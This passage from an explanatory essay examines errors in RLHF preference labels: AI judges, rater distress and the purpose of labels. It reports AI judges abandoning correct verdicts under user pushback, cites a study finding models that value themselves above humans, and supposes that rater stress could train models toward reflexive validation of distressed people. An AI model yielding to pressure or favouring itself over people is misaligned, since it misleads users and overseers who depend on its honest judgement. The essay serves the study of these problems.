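Social pressure had a larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but argued that the other answer was much better, the median judge switched its choice 91% of the time. This would matter if a developer discussed each verdict with the judge, but automatic labelling software usually just records the first verdict. The fifteen judges are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

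A judge can also be consistent and wrong. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Yet they also found models that valued themselves above humans. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers, because the order can affect a model's choice too.

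AI judges may reduce random error while making systematic error worse. A thousand raters have different quirks, which partly cancel out, but a developer who uses one judge for every label builds its quirks into the whole dataset. Checking the judge against human ratings doesn't remove this risk because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, close agreement proves little if the human ratings are themselves unreliable.

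### An untested hypothesis about distress

A shared bias could also come from raters' working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. Training an AI with a reward model based on their ratings might then lead it to respond that way, particularly to people in distress.

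In one illustration, distressed raters supply 20% of the labels, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. This raises the overall share choosing that answer by 3 percentage points. If the answers would otherwise have tied, the validating one gains a reward advantage of about 0.12, which collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove. Shared conditions would also make raters' answers more alike, so a thousand raters might provide no more information than about fifty independent ones.

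All these numbers are hypothetical. Reports document psychological strain mainly among content moderators and people who label harmful material, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validation grows as they see more disturbing content. Testing this requires records that AI companies keep private. The researchers' planned pilot study would use public models to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but it could not show that distressed raters caused the style.

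### Which errors matter depends on the purpose of the labels

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely say why raters' judgements should count. Raters might extend the developers' own judgement to more cases, provide evidence, or have authority to decide how a model should behave. An instruction to choose "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers leaves it unclear whether raters should apply company policy, their own standards or the public's.

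In their 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. By that standard, a label is wrong if the researchers would have chosen differently, even if the rater never changes her mind. Comparing labels with the researchers' own answers catches such errors. But if both groups answer the same badly worded question, they may share a framing effect that the comparison cannot detect.

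When labels are evidence about a fact, such as a safe dose of medicine, the raters' expertise matters more than their representativeness, and averaging several independent judgements helps. Labels can also be evidence of public opinion, for instance about whether a word is offensive. Disagreement is then part of what the developer wants to measure, and random inconsistency matters less than a question that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters were more lenient, so excluding them might make the public seem stricter than it is.

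Authority is different because it depends on who the raters are, not on whether they are right. Coyne suggests relying on it for politically controversial questions, such as whether an AI should take a stance on a disputed election. A representative group would act as a small legislature, whose members would keep their votes even if they changed their minds. The serious errors are an unrepresentative group, a leading question or a missing option. If the developer's choice of wording decides the result, the group has not really made the decision, and Coyne warns that the developer may still use the group's verdict to appear less responsible for what the model does.
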